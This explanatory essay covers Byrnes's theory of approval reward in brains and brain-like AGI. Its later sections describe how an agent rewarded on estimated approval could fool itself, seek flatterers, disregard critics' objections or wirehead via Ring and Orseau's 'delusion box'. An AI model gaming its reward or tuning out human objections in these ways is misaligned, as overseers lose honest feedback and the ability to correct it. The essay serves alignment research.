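# Approval reward computed from an agent's own model of other minds

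## Why approval has to be inferred

Approval reward is the reward an agent receives when it believes another person feels good or bad about it. The reward is a number, and a negative value works as a punishment. The name comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who proposes that human brains contain an innate drive of this kind. In *Social drives 2* (2025), he traces much of social life to this drive, including the wish for credit, the fear of blame, the pursuit of prestige and the habit of following the norms of people one admires.

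Byrnes is also considering whether programmers should build something similar into a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that learns by the same kinds of algorithm as the human brain. His reason, given in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), is that in people the drive seems to support honesty, helpfulness and respect for what others want, and an AGI that lacked these might pursue its goals ruthlessly. But in a comment on his essay *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he wrote that he has strong concerns that approval reward won't work in an AGI, though he has no proof that it can't.

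Approval is in another person's mind, where no sensor can detect it, so an agent has to infer it from what it can see and hear. The agent is then rewarded for concluding that people approve of it, and it may come to conclude this even when they don't.

### Reward, prediction and value

Suppose Nadia is hungry and eats a cinnamon bun. The bun is sweet, and her brain issues a reward. Reward here means a signal inside the brain, which things like the bun tend to cause. The reward function is the fixed rule that scores her situation this way. Nadia never had to learn that sweetness is good when she is hungry. Byrnes locates the human reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022) uses hunger as a model of how the brain might implement such a rule. In this model, one group of neurons in the hypothalamus responds to under-nourishment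 by producing the feeling of hunger, starting to reward the cortex for getting food, and reducing fertility and growth.

Nadia has to learn nearly everything else about the bakery. After a week or two she knows how the street smells when the ovens are on, how fast the queue moves, and that the shop closes on Mondays. On Byrnes's account, her brain learns this by constantly predicting what she will see, hear and smell next, and correcting itself when a prediction fails. If she expects an open door on Monday and finds a shutter, the mistake changes what she expects next time, whether or not she wanted a bun that day. This is self-supervised predictive learning, and it involves no reward. It produces the world model, the agent's learned model of how things are and what will happen, including what goes on in other people's minds.

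Nadia must also decide which way to walk before she tastes any sugar. For that she relies on a value estimate, a learned guess at how much reward a situation or plan will bring. The reward she gets then corrects this guess, so the detour loses its appeal after a few stale buns. She also learns from a second kind of error, a wrong prediction about the world, which corrects her world model instead.

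The value estimate can also differ from the reward function's output. *Reward Function Design* (2025), another of Byrnes's essays, gives the example of a highly addictive drug. Taking the drug would produce a high reward, but many people refuse to try it because they do not want to become addicts. They assign the plan a low value, and this estimate determines their choice because the reward could only arrive after they took the drug.

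Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, which takes up Byrnes's ideas, similarly divides the brain into a part that learns almost anything from experience and a mostly hardwired part that sets the goals and reward signals. In an AGI of this design, programmers would fill the role that evolution played for people. Byrnes writes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) that the source code would contain a slot for the reward function, where the programmers could write anything they liked.

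### A drive without a sensor

The rule for sweetness is easy to write. Receptors on the tongue respond to sugar, and their signals reach the brain along the same nerves in everyone. A rule that rewards those signals during hunger needs no concept of a bun or a bakery. It also doesn't depend on what Nadia believes. An artificial sweetener can activate the same receptors, so her drink will taste sweet even if she knows it contains no sugar.

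Now suppose she brings a box of buns to the office because she wants her colleague Owen to think well of her. She can see his face and hear his voice, but she can't directly observe his opinion of her.

A designer might try to get around this by rewarding outward signs of approval, such as a smile or a "thank you". Byrnes calls such reward functions "behaviorist", meaning that they depend only on visible actions and the state of the world, and he thinks they fail in a predictable way. A rule that punishes lying whenever someone notices the lie teaches the agent the same lessons as a rule that punishes getting caught. Likewise, a rule that rewards smiles gives the same reward for a smile of gratitude as for one the agent got by a trick.

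People do not seem to work like that in any case. In *Social drives 1* (2025) Byrnes describes someone who hears a confusing remark from an important person and realises an hour later that it was a compliment. The pleasure comes with the realisation, when only the person's belief has changed. Byrnes makes a similar point about spiders. A brain can have a built-in detector for a large spider in the field of view, but no detector can respond to an unseen spider elsewhere in the room. If fear depended on seeing the spider, shutting one's eyes would end it. To be useful, fear has to extend to what the animal believes, just as concern for approval has to extend to what Owen says about Nadia once she has left the kitchen.

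Byrnes argues that approval is rewarding in itself, and not just something people learn to value because being liked is useful. He observes that small children crave admiration even when it brings them nothing, and that he would be happier to hear that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than to hear the same of an obscure official who could do far more for his life. This evidence comes from everyday observation and introspection, not experiments. It shows fairly well that people react to their beliefs about approval, including approval they will never witness. It is weaker evidence that the reaction is innate, since a habit learned for its benefits can persist after those benefits stop.

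### Pointing at an unlabelled concept

If the reward has to follow a belief, the reward function needs some way to pick out the right belief, which is hard. Byrnes imagines that an acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark about politics which implies that she thinks he is stupid. A pattern of neurons in his cortex represents Rita, her remark and the implied insult, and it should trigger an innate reaction. But he learned everything in the pattern during his own lifetime, from who Rita is to how people hint at things, by finding regularities in what he sensed and then regularities among those regularities. The resulting world model is an enormous store of unlabeled concepts. The concept "she thinks I'm stupid" will be in different places in different people's brains, and the genes that specify the reward function are fixed before a person learns the concept, so they can't specify where it will be.

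The grounding problem is how to tie a learned internal concept, such as "she is pleased with me", to the thing in the world that it is meant to track. The genome cannot simply wire the right neurons to the reaction, because nothing in the genome indicates which neurons those will be. The brain cannot simply learn the connection either, because a learning algorithm needs a teaching signal that marks when disapproval really occurred. If the brain already had that signal, there would be no problem to solve. Programmers designing the reward function for a brain-like AGI would face the same problem, because they too would be writing a fixed rule about a model whose contents nobody has labelled.

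Byrnes admits that a critic could argue instead that the brain does not learn its world model from scratch. The genome could then refer to an inborn concept of approval. He doubts that this would help much. In his 2026 notes, he considers building emotional concepts into an AGI by hand and guesses that the idea does not make sense, because the hard part is relating a concept such as "pleased" to faces, tones of voice and situations, and the system would have to learn those relations anyway.

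A fixed rule can pick out a learned concept when the target has a recognisable look. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object nearby, usually its mother, and follows it around from then on. Byrnes suggests a mechanism that he claims only is plausible. A crude image detector in the bird's brainstem reacts to anything roughly mother-like, and its reaction trains a second detector on the details of what is in view. The training stops permanently after those few hours. This method is simple but can settle on the wrong target, and goslings without a mother have famously attached themselves to boots and boxes.

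Approval doesn't always look the same. Owen might show it by grinning, nodding, asking for the recipe, or silently taking a second bun, and in other circumstances the same grin would be mockery. Human brains must still have some way to recognize approval. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* (2026) raises a closely related puzzle: people reliably learn what high status is, and evolution somehow got many of them to want it. Byrnes's candidate solution is a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem that responds to signs of feeling in other people.

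### From true approval to reward

Two symbols help to keep the parts separate. True approval, A, is what the other person really thinks or feels about the agent. Estimated approval, written Â and read "A-hat", is what the agent's own model implies that the person thinks or feels. They are connected as follows:

A → evidence → Â → reward

Owen's opinion of Nadia affects what he says, his facial expressions and whether he clicks "like" on her message about the buns. Nadia estimates his opinion from this evidence, and her reward rises or falls with her estimate. Owen's opinion itself is not an input to the calculation. The reward also depends on who the other person is. In Byrnes's theory, the approval of someone important counts for more than a stranger's, and an enemy's disapproval may not hurt.

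Suppose that, on a scale from −10 to +10, Owen's true opinion is −2, because he told Nadia last week that he had given up sugar and she has forgotten. He says "how kind of you" and takes a bun. Nadia estimates his opinion at +6 and receives the corresponding reward. Her reward function has worked correctly. The 8-point error arose in her estimate, before the reward was computed, and the reward doesn't reveal it.

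In Byrnes's theory, the reward depends on how the other person seems to feel, which he notes can differ from how they actually feel. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), he describes a man who is proud of his honesty because someone he admires prizes honesty. He adds in a footnote that the man's belief about his idol is what matters, regardless of what the idol really thinks.

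There are four places where Â can part company with A.

**The evidence can be misleading.** Owen was being polite, and a sensible observer in Nadia's place would have drawn the same conclusion. People also have reasons to mislead others on purpose. Byrnes remarks that anyone who cares about another person's feelings can be manipulated by a good actor, and that this applies to approval as much as to sympathy.

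**The agent misreads adequate evidence.** In an example Byrnes invented but based on a child he knows, an eight-year-old begs an adult to watch him beat a video game boss. The adult says before and after that he doesn't care, but the boy beams and thanks him. The boy loves the game, so his brain by default associates watching it with delight, and the adult's plain words don't change that association.

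**The agent chooses what evidence it sees.** Nadia notices that Owen is lukewarm about her buns, so she takes them to the accounts department, where everyone loves them. She may judge each person there correctly and still greatly overestimate how much the office as a whole likes her buns. Byrnes describes people drifting away from friends who disapprove of their interests, and powerful people surrounding themselves with flunkies.

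An agent can imagine approval without any evidence of it. On the train home, Nadia pictures Owen telling his wife about the buns and feels a little pleased. Byrnes calls this a faint echo of the reward for really impressing someone, but people can get it at any moment. He would not be surprised if some people did so 10,000 times a day, though that figure is a guess.

These faults need different remedies. A better understanding of people would help Nadia see through politeness and would prevent most misreadings. It would not get her to return to Owen's end of the office, and it might even help her spot people to avoid more quickly. More frequent contact with real people would limit what she can imagine about them, but she would learn nothing from it if they all flattered her.

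### Three positions

There are three positions on whether an agent rewarded according to Â, its estimate of approval, will keep Â close to the actual approval A, particularly once it becomes much more capable than the people whose approval it seeks. The first is that the reward corrupts the estimate. Believing that people approve is rewarded whether or not the belief is true, so the agent drifts towards whatever thoughts, companions and habits of attention produce that belief, with wireheading (interference with the reward signal or its inputs) as the extreme case. The second is that predictive learning keeps the estimate accurate, because prediction errors correct the agent's beliefs about people regardless of the reward, and a highly intelligent agent would not keep a false belief for long. The third is that a model of the present overseer, the person whose judgement is supposed to guide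 the agent, should rate each plan before the agent acts on it, so that a plan to deceive or flatter the overseer scores badly from the start. This position goes back to *Approval directed agents*, a text on Arbital by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

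## How a brain might turn inferred approval into reward

The three positions disagree about how a reward for approval affects an agent's beliefs, which depends partly on how the agent computes the reward. Byrnes had been stuck since 2019 on how the human brain computes it. He proposed a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and extended it in *Social drives 1* (2025).

Byrnes proposes a solution to the grounding problem in which inborn detectors react to the presence of another person, and learning extends that reaction to merely thinking about someone. A brief shift of attention then lets a signal that normally tracks Nadia's own feelings track Owen's instead.

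### Detecting a person

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from experience, and a steering subsystem, which is mostly hardwired. The learning subsystem consists mainly of the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and its connections start out random. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem and includes the reward function.

Signals from the senses also reach the steering subsystem, where simple circuits react to rough patterns of shape and movement. These circuits make mistakes, so one that detects spiders can respond to a harmless centipede and may miss a venomous spider that is sitting still.

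Byrnes thinks people have similar detectors for other people, which react to faces, voices, touch and the human way of walking. He is confident because nearly all animals behave differently towards their own species, for instance when they mate, fight or huddle. He proposes that all these detectors switch on one signal in the steering subsystem, the "thinking of a conspecific" flag, where a conspecific is a member of the same species. When Owen walks into the kitchen, the flag in Nadia's brain switches on, but it carries no information about who he is or what he feels.

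### From a sight to a thought

Nadia's fear also has to extend to spiders she can't see. Byrnes explains this with a short-term predictor, a small learning circuit. It takes in whatever the cortex currently represents, produces an output, and compares that output with a reaction in the steering subsystem, such as a jump in arousal. Any difference is an error that changes the predictor. After a few encounters, the output rises at the sight of a spider, the word "spider" or the corner of the storeroom where Nadia last saw one.

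The output can then set off the reaction by itself, so Nadia jumps when she is told there is a spider, just as she would if she saw one. Similarly, the flag for other people can switch on when she is alone on the train, thinking about Owen.

The predictor's place in the reward function matters because rewards correct Nadia's value estimate, which also generalises from one situation to similar ones. If she only expected to feel bad about unseen spiders, and no punishment followed, she would soon stop expecting it. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes argues that the brain also generalises before it issues the reward, so the thought of an unseen spider produces a real punishment and the fear lasts. In the same way, Nadia's belief that Owen likes her can produce a real reward, which can make approval a lasting goal for her.

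A predictor that learned at every moment would pick up useless connections. If a spider ran across the counter while Nadia was daydreaming about Lisbon, her predictor might link Lisbon with alarm. Byrnes proposes that the steering subsystem prevents this in two ways. The spider detector triggers a reflex that turns her eyes and attention to the spider, so she stops thinking about Lisbon. The steering subsystem also controls the learning rate, which is how much an error changes the predictor, and keeps it above zero for this predictor only while Nadia attends to what she is seeing. When she pictures or remembers something, the predictor still produces an output but doesn't learn.

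### Reading another person's feeling

Nadia's cortex also models the inside of her body, including her heartbeat, tension and pain. Normally these models have to fit the signals arriving from her body. One short-term predictor takes the models as input and learns that when Nadia feels pleased, her steering subsystem is in its pleasure state. Without this predictor, her feeling of pleasure would be an unlabelled pattern in the cortex, and the predictor turns it into a signal that a fixed rule can use.

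Byrnes proposes that when Owen walks in and the flag switches on, it cuts off Nadia's attention to her own body for a fraction of a second. During that time, her models of feeling don't have to match her own pulse or stomach, so they settle into whatever fits the rest of her thoughts. Because her thoughts have just turned to Owen, that is how Owen seems to feel. The predictor responds to this pattern as it would to a feeling of Nadia's own. Because the flag is on at the same moment, the steering subsystem can use the output as a signal of Owen's feeling. When that feeling is about Nadia, the signal supplies Â, the estimate on which her reward depends.

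The predictor must not learn while a person is attending to someone else. Suppose Owen burns his hand on the kettle while Nadia, who is watching, feels no pain. If her predictor were still learning, it would register an error, and after enough such errors it would stop responding to other people's pain. Byrnes avoids this by letting the predictor learn only while Nadia attends to her own body.

He gives the example of a tyrannical boss. One predictor uses what the employee sees and learns that the boss's approach means stress for the employee. Another uses the employee's models of feeling and responds when the boss herself seems stressed. The steering subsystem therefore receives separate signals for how the situation feels to the employee and how it seems to feel to the boss.

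Byrnes calls this process a transient empathetic simulation, but he warns that even this name may make it sound more elaborate than it is. Nadia's world model only has to connect Owen, as he looks and sounds now, with a feeling, so she doesn't have to imagine being him.

The process also works only for feelings. Nadia can work out whether Owen can see the clock from his chair, but the steering subsystem has no innate response to clocks, so it can't use the answer. It does have innate responses connected with pleasure, pain and arousal. Byrnes concludes that social instincts can react directly to what another person seems to feel, but not to what that person sees or thinks.

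### One circuit for sympathy and approval

Byrnes proposes that a "compassion / spite circuit" then turns the signal into reward, using two further quantities to determine how another person's feeling affects Nadia.

One is a setting that runs from friend to enemy. When it is positive, Nadia finds Owen's pleasure rewarding and his distress unpleasant. When it is negative, the effect reverses, and she enjoys seeing him miserable. Byrnes leaves open most of what determines the setting, but he suggests that it moves towards "friend" when thoughts of a person go together with good experiences, such as being given food.

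The other is physiological arousal, meaning how alert and activated the body is. Byrnes means a jump in arousal that lasts a fraction of a second as Nadia notices and recognises someone, not her general alertness that morning. The jump reflects how much seems to be at stake. She may feel equally friendly towards her neighbour and her boss, but her boss's frown will affect her more.

Byrnes used to think that people want others' approval in proportion to how much they admire them. By 2024 he had come to think that the stakes matter more than admiration. A boss whom Nadia only mildly likes can still have a large effect on her.

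Byrnes draws the circuit as a diagram without numbers. A simple version of the rule is:

```
if thinking_of_a_person:
    reward = their_feeling × friend_or_enemy × arousal
else:
    reward = 0
```

Here `their_feeling` runs from −1 for misery to +1 for delight, `friend_or_enemy` runs from −1 to +1, and `arousal` runs from 0 to 1. The result is only what this circuit adds to Nadia's total reward. Multiplication is a simplification, since Byrnes thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself, as when someone feels overwhelmed.

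The rule doesn't depend on what Owen's feeling is about. If he is chuckling over a newspaper across the room, Nadia gets some reward because a friend is happy. Byrnes calls this sympathy reward. He argues that approval reward doesn't need an extra component to check whether Owen's pleasure concerns Nadia, because of when the circuit is most active.

The detectors respond strongly when someone makes eye contact with Nadia, turns to face her, or walks up and says "hey". The other person is nearly always thinking about her then. A large share of the circuit's reward therefore comes when someone is pleased and thinking about her, and she comes to want people to be pleased with her. The short-term predictors then extend this to times when nobody else is in the room.

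*Social drives 1* sorts the circuit's output into four kinds of reward:

| | The other person is thinking about Nadia | The other person is not thinking about Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Approval reward: she wants to be liked and given credit | Sympathy reward: she wants the person to be happy |
| **Enemy** | Provocation reward: she wants to pick a fight | Schadenfreude reward: she wants the person to suffer |

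Byrnes's impression is that sympathy and the desire for approval vary somewhat independently from person to person. He suggests that one circuit could still produce both, because people differ in what activates it. Someone who barely reacts to a voice in the distance but reliably reacts to eye contact would get most of the circuit's reward from approval.

Byrnes proposes roughly the reverse for many autistic people. They may react strongly to a person at the edge of their vision but find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it. They may therefore have fewer of the experiences that teach a person to want approval. This explanation is speculative. Byrnes also predicts that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, will tend to care more about status relative to compassion, but he says he didn't check.

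### A smile in the kitchen

Suppose Nadia tells a joke about the office printer. Owen, now a friend, looks up from his phone, meets her eye and smiles. His face and gaze trigger her detectors, which switch on the flag. Her attention shifts to him and her arousal rises to 0.5, partly because eye contact is arousing in itself and partly because she cares about his opinion.

A moment ago she was tense because she wasn't sure the joke would work. The flag stops her from attending to that tension. Her models of feeling settle into amusement, which she has learned to connect with a smile like this one, and the predictor outputs a pleasure value of +0.7. If Owen is at +0.8 on the scale from enemy to friend, the reward is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.28.

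The reward also changes what Nadia wants. On Byrnes's account, a desire forms when a concept is active just before a reward and so comes to seem good in itself. Here the concept is Owen liking her joke, so she will probably try another one tomorrow. The desire lasts only if the concept keeps predicting reward.

If Owen winces instead, with a feeling of −0.7, the reward is −0.28. It is also −0.28 if the person smiling is an enemy at −0.8, because an enemy's pleasure is unpleasant to her. If the smile comes from her boss and her arousal is 1 instead of 0.5, the reward doubles to 0.56.

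As with the buns, a polite smile that Nadia takes for a real one gives her the same reward. She can also be right that Owen is amused but wrong about why, for example if he is amused by a message on his phone. The reward is still 0.28, because the rule has no input for the cause of his pleasure. If Nadia believes that her joke amused him, the reward will strengthen her desire to amuse him with jokes.

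### How much is conjecture

Byrnes says he becomes less confident as the argument proceeds. He calls the division into two subsystems, the innate detectors, and the short-term predictors "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and the brief simulation of another person's feeling. The circuits for particular social drives, on which approval reward depends, are much more speculative, and he calls them "oversimplified at best".

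Nobody has identified the cell groups that the circuit would need. Byrnes guesses that the flag for other people is in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, which has many small cell groups, often with social functions. For the friend-or-enemy setting, he expects two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as hunger and fullness neurons do, probably somewhere in the medial hypothalamus.

He proposes looking for the flag by first finding an innate detector, such as the one for faces, and then studying each group of cells that receives its output. If the detectors for faces, voices and touch had no common target, that would be evidence against a single flag.

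The evidence from animals is also inconclusive. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats freed trapped companions, but only companions they were friendly with. This fits a circuit that makes a friend's distress unpleasant. But as he points out, rats might find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding, which wouldn't require simulating its feelings.

In the comments on *Social drives 1*, a reader raises two apparent counterexamples: people can admire a rival or feel compassion for a wounded enemy soldier. Byrnes replies that the friend-or-enemy setting can switch within a second or two, depending on which aspect of the person one is thinking about. The reader finds this plausible but worries that Byrnes is adding parts to the model as he goes. The reader suggests testing the explanation by recording people's brow and cheek muscles while prompts draw their attention to someone's good and bad sides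 in turn.

Byrnes doubts that such experiments would settle much, because he could explain almost any result. If people who look at the audience more have worse stage fright, he could say that eye contact causes the fear. If they have milder stage fright, he could say that frightened people avoid looking. This is a serious weakness, because a theory that fits either result gains no support from either. Byrnes relies instead on the theory's combined fit with neuroscience, evolution and ordinary life. That fit makes the circuit a reasonable candidate, but it doesn't show that human brains contain it.

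### Conforming without seeking approval

People might also follow norms for reasons that have little to do with approval. In *The sense of should*, Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) start from Adam Smith's distinction between the desire for approval and the desire to be what people ought to approve of. Someone who cared only about reputation would only need to appear to follow the rules. Theriault and colleagues propose that people also feel obliged to do what others expect, without aiming at any social reward, and they call this feeling a sense of should.

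One proposed explanation is based on the brain's energy use. An adult's brain uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, much of it for signalling between neurons. In this model, the brain saves energy by predicting what its senses will register and passing on only the errors. An unpredictable environment produces more errors, so the brain uses more energy.

Other people are a large part of that environment, and what they do depends partly on what Nadia does. Suppose Owen expects her to arrive at nine, say good morning and put a box of buns on the table. If she does, he has no reason to change his behaviour, and she can go on predicting it. If she arrives at noon and says nothing, he may revise his picture of her and start acting in ways she didn't foresee. The argument has this form, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

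Nadia's prediction error ∝ change in Owen's behaviour ∝ change in Owen's model of her ∝ |b − p|

Here b is what Nadia does and p is what Owen predicted she would do. Each is represented as a list of features that are either present or absent, so the difference between them grows as more features fail to match. Nadia can keep the difference small by working out what Owen expects and doing it.

A person learns from experience that surprising others tends to make her surroundings less predictable, which is often unpleasant. She then begins to feel uneasy before she breaks an expectation, even if nobody would punish her for it. Theriault and colleagues think this feeling could develop from general abilities such as memory and associative learning, and they don't assume it is innate.

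There is some evidence that unpredictability is harmful in itself. The paper cites an experiment in which rats developed roughly half as many ulcers, and ulcers half as large, when a signal warned them of electric shocks, even though they couldn't escape the shocks. But electric shocks are very different from everyday greetings. The paper describes its model as a simplified sketch and says that the exact relation between prediction error and energy cost is unknown. It also acknowledges that a particular mental task raises the brain's energy use only slightly, which leaves open how much energy Nadia saves by conforming on any one occasion. The same researchers later answered published comments on the paper in *Situating and extending the sense of should* (2021).

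Their account only partly rivals Byrnes's, since they agree that people also seek a good reputation. But they argue that reputation can't be the whole explanation of conformity, noting that non-conformists are often popular. Byrnes's theory can easily accommodate this popularity, because approval reward favours whatever pleases people, whether or not they expected it.

In Byrnes's theory, Nadia must infer what Owen feels, and in Theriault and colleagues' account of the sense of should, she must infer what he predicts. If she wrongly thinks that he is pleased, the circuit rewards her anyway, but if she is wrong about what he predicts, his reaction may surprise her. Theriault and colleagues suggest that people use such surprises to correct their idea of what others expect.

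### An observation that would separate them

What people expect is usually similar to what would please them, so ordinary conformity fits both approval reward and the sense of should. A useful test would separate expectation from approval. Suppose Owen expects Nadia to be late, as she usually is, but would be delighted if she came on time. Approval reward gives her a reason to be punctual, while the sense of should pulls her towards being late, because that is what he predicts.

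An experimenter could tell each participant what an observer predicts they will do and what the observer would like them to do, vary the two independently, and record the participants' choices and how uneasy they felt. If the observer's wishes influenced people and the predictions did not, the result would favour approval reward. If people also felt drawn towards behaviour that the observer predicted but disliked, the sense of should would explain this and approval reward would not.

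The participants would have to deal with the observer again, since otherwise the observer's later behaviour could not become harder for them to predict. They would also have to be unsure exactly how the observer would react to a surprise. Theriault and colleagues acknowledge that breaking someone's expectation need not make that person less predictable if one already knows what they will do next.

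Behaviour that is expected but unwelcome would be a better test than a pleasant surprise, because it brings neither approval nor anything new to learn. If people enjoy giving unexpected presents, this fits approval reward, but Theriault and colleagues can explain it too. They argue that people sometimes seek out surprises to learn, that arousal can be pleasant, and that someone expecting a present usually expects some surprise.

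The experiment might well show that both motives operate in the same people. In that case, some of the human norm-following that Byrnes attributes to approval reward would come from a desire for predictability, and an AGI with only the approval circuit would lack that desire.

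## The case that wanting approval corrupts the estimate

Nadia's reward for her jokes depends on Â, her estimate of Owen's approval. She can get more reward by telling funnier jokes, or by noticing his smiles and missing his winces.

The reward will strengthen any habit of attention or interpretation that raises Â, the agent's estimate of approval, whether or not A, the true approval, has also risen.

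Suppose Owen writes, "Thanks for the buns! I'm trying to cut down, though." Nadia finds it pleasant to dwell on the thanks and unpleasant to dwell on the hint. In Byrnes's theory, a thought can bring reward by itself, so each time she dwells on the thanks, she becomes a little more likely to do so again. After a few hundred such messages, she may automatically read them as thanks and pass over the hint, without ever having decided to fool herself.

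Earning approval is usually harder than taking a shortcut. To win Owen over, Nadia would have to find out what he likes, learn to bake without sugar and wait for his reaction, whereas skipping half a sentence takes no effort and works immediately. On this view, greater intelligence makes the problem worse, because a more capable agent would have more shortcuts. It could choose its company more carefully, influence what people told it and think of better excuses for a critic's frown.

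### Five ways to escape disapproval

Byrnes lists five circumstances in which someone's disapproval fails to hurt. In the simplified rule for his circuit, Owen's wince gave Nadia a reward of −0.28. Each escape changes a different part of the calculation:

| How Nadia escapes | What changes in the rule | Her reward |
|---|---|---|
| She stops thinking about Owen | The flag for other people switches off | 0 |
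| She thinks about him, but not as a person | The flag stays off | 0 |
| She comes to see him as an enemy | `friend_or_enemy` goes from +0.8 to −0.8 | +0.28 |
| She decides that he is unimportant | `arousal` falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | −0.056 |
| She takes the wince for a stifled laugh | `their_feeling` goes from −0.7 to +0.7 | +0.28 |

Byrnes argues that disapproval motivates all five, because each of them reduces or removes the punishment. *Social drives 1* makes the same argument about sympathy. Seeing a friend suffer is unpleasant, so people want to help, but they also want to look away or find reasons to believe the friend is fine. Byrnes attributes this to motivated reasoning, in which the appeal of a conclusion affects what a person looks at and thinks about.

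Only misreading the wince immediately makes Â, Nadia's estimate of Owen's approval, wrong. If she stops thinking about him, the estimate goes out of date. If she sees him as an enemy or as unimportant, she may still know exactly what he thinks of her but no longer care. An AGI could therefore have an accurate Â and still disregard people's objections.

A programmer could block one escape by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend". Byrnes considers this but objects that an AGI without spite might misread spiteful people, because in his theory the agent uses its own feelings to read other people's. He suspects that AGIs may need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

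Looking away or covering one's face in embarrassment may be an everyday example of escape. Byrnes suggests that people do this because eye contact raises arousal on both sides and makes disapproval hurt more. He acknowledges that the gesture could instead be a separate innate reaction or a custom.

Strengthening the drive for approval might not make an AGI more considerate. In a discussion of sympathy, Byrnes compares a distressed person to litter in a park. Someone might pick up a single wrapper to make a spot pleasant, but would go elsewhere if rubbish covered the grass. If approval works the same way, an AGI with a stronger drive could end up avoiding its critics.

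Byrnes, however, is more puzzled that anyone pays attention to a suffering friend than that people look away. He suggests that anxiety can hold their attention against their wishes, and that love, a general interest in people and the wish to seem compassionate also help. Anxiety probably keeps people's attention on disapproval too, since they often go over a critical remark for days. An AGI with approval reward but nothing like anxiety would lack this check against looking away.

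### What a small bias is worth

Suppose Nadia has ten acquaintances at work. Six approve of her (+1 each) and four disapprove (−1 each), so the true mean approval is (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2.

Now suppose she pays attention to each critic half as often as to each admirer. Each critic then has a weight of 0.5:

perceived mean = (6 × 1 − 4 × 0.5) / (6 + 4 × 0.5) = 4 / 8 = 0.5

Nadia has judged each person correctly, and nobody has changed their mind, but the mean she perceives is two and a half times the true one. To raise the true mean to at least 0.5, she would have to win over two of her four critics. If she paid attention to the critics only a quarter as often, the perceived mean would be about 0.71, and if she ignored them, it would be 1.

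If she knew about this, she could correct for it by counting each encounter with a critic twice, which would bring the average back to 0.2. But in Byrnes's theory the reward comes at each encounter, before she makes any correction. If each encounter gives her a reward equal to that person's opinion, her average reward is 0.5 even if she knows that four people in ten dislike her. The habit can therefore persist even if she has no false belief about the office as a whole.

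### Flunkies and mutual admiration

Byrnes thinks powerful people end up surrounded by flunkies for two reasons. First, they can choose their company, and approval reward makes it pleasant to choose admirers. Second, their subordinates also want approval, especially from important people, so even those who started out frank may become flatterers. Byrnes considers himself frank and independent-minded, but the few times he has talked to famous people he admires, he has felt an unusually strong pull to please and impress them right away.

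If Nadia ran the company and her only mistake was surrounding herself with the wrong people, she could still learn something from their faces. Once her staff are flattering her, their faces mislead her, however well she reads them. Byrnes raises this because he wants to know how approval reward holds up under extreme imbalances of power, which an AGI much more capable than people might well create. His account is anecdotal, but it describes two ways power could widen the gap between Â and A.

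If admiration is so rewarding, a group of friends could agree to adore one another and stop trying to impress anyone else. A reader asked Byrnes what prevents this. He replied that he couldn't be fully confident because he doesn't yet understand all of human social instincts. He noted that close groups of friends do exist and that people greatly enjoy them, but he suggested two limits.

Arousal is one limit. Suppose Zoe will think her friend Nadia is wonderful whatever Nadia does. Little is at stake when they meet, so Nadia's arousal drops and she starts to take Zoe for granted. In the simplified rule, Zoe's delight might give a reward of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, while mild approval from Nadia's boss gives 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16. Nadia gets about twice as much reward from her boss, so she will put her effort there.

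The other limit is that people show admiration partly by deferring to what the other person wants. If Zoe wants to talk about dinosaurs but listens to Nadia talk about trains all evening, this is good evidence that she admires Nadia, or fears her. They can't both defer at once, and whoever does gives up something else she wanted. The reader then asked why friends don't come to share the same interests. Byrnes answered that if two eight-year-olds have read the same book, neither can thrill the other with a new fact, so both lose a chance to impress.

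These limits restrict how much reward people can get from a circle of admirers, but they don't make anyone's estimate more accurate. When Nadia tires of Zoe and turns to her boss, she can misjudge her boss too. An AGI might not have these limits if its reward didn't fade with familiarity or if it wanted only approval.

### The delusion box

Wireheading is the extreme case, and its name alludes to experiments with electrodes. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that electrically stimulating certain areas of a rat's brain worked as a reward. An agent that can stimulate itself this way no longer needs to do what the reward was meant to encourage.

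Ring and Orseau examine a mathematical version of this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They model their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. Each agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a score for the agent's history of observations and actions. According to the wiki article *Delusion Box*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel.

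Ring and Orseau place a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, and the agent can program the box to change it:

what the agent observes = d(what the world sends)

Here d is the box's program. At first it changes nothing, but the agent can rewrite it at every step. Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents would rewrite it.

**The reward-seeking agent** receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It programs the box to replace this number with 1. Suppose it thinks there is a probability P that it has such a box, and that it would earn an average reward of r without using it. Using the box has an expected reward of at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the maximum whenever there was no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

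P > 1 / (2 − r)

This happens once P exceeds about 0.67 if r is 0.5, or about 0.56 if r is 0.2, so an agent that gets less reward for acting honestly needs less evidence before it cheats.

The goal-seeking agent scores 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and it prefers to reach it early. Because only its observations count, it makes the box display success whenever that is quicker than achieving it.

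The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation, so it makes the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict. Self-supervised predictive learning doesn't necessarily have the same flaw, because it corrects predictions about the observations it receives and doesn't choose them.

**The knowledge-seeking agent** tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible. It learns nothing about the world behind the box from observations it wrote itself, so Ring and Orseau expect it not to use the box consistently.

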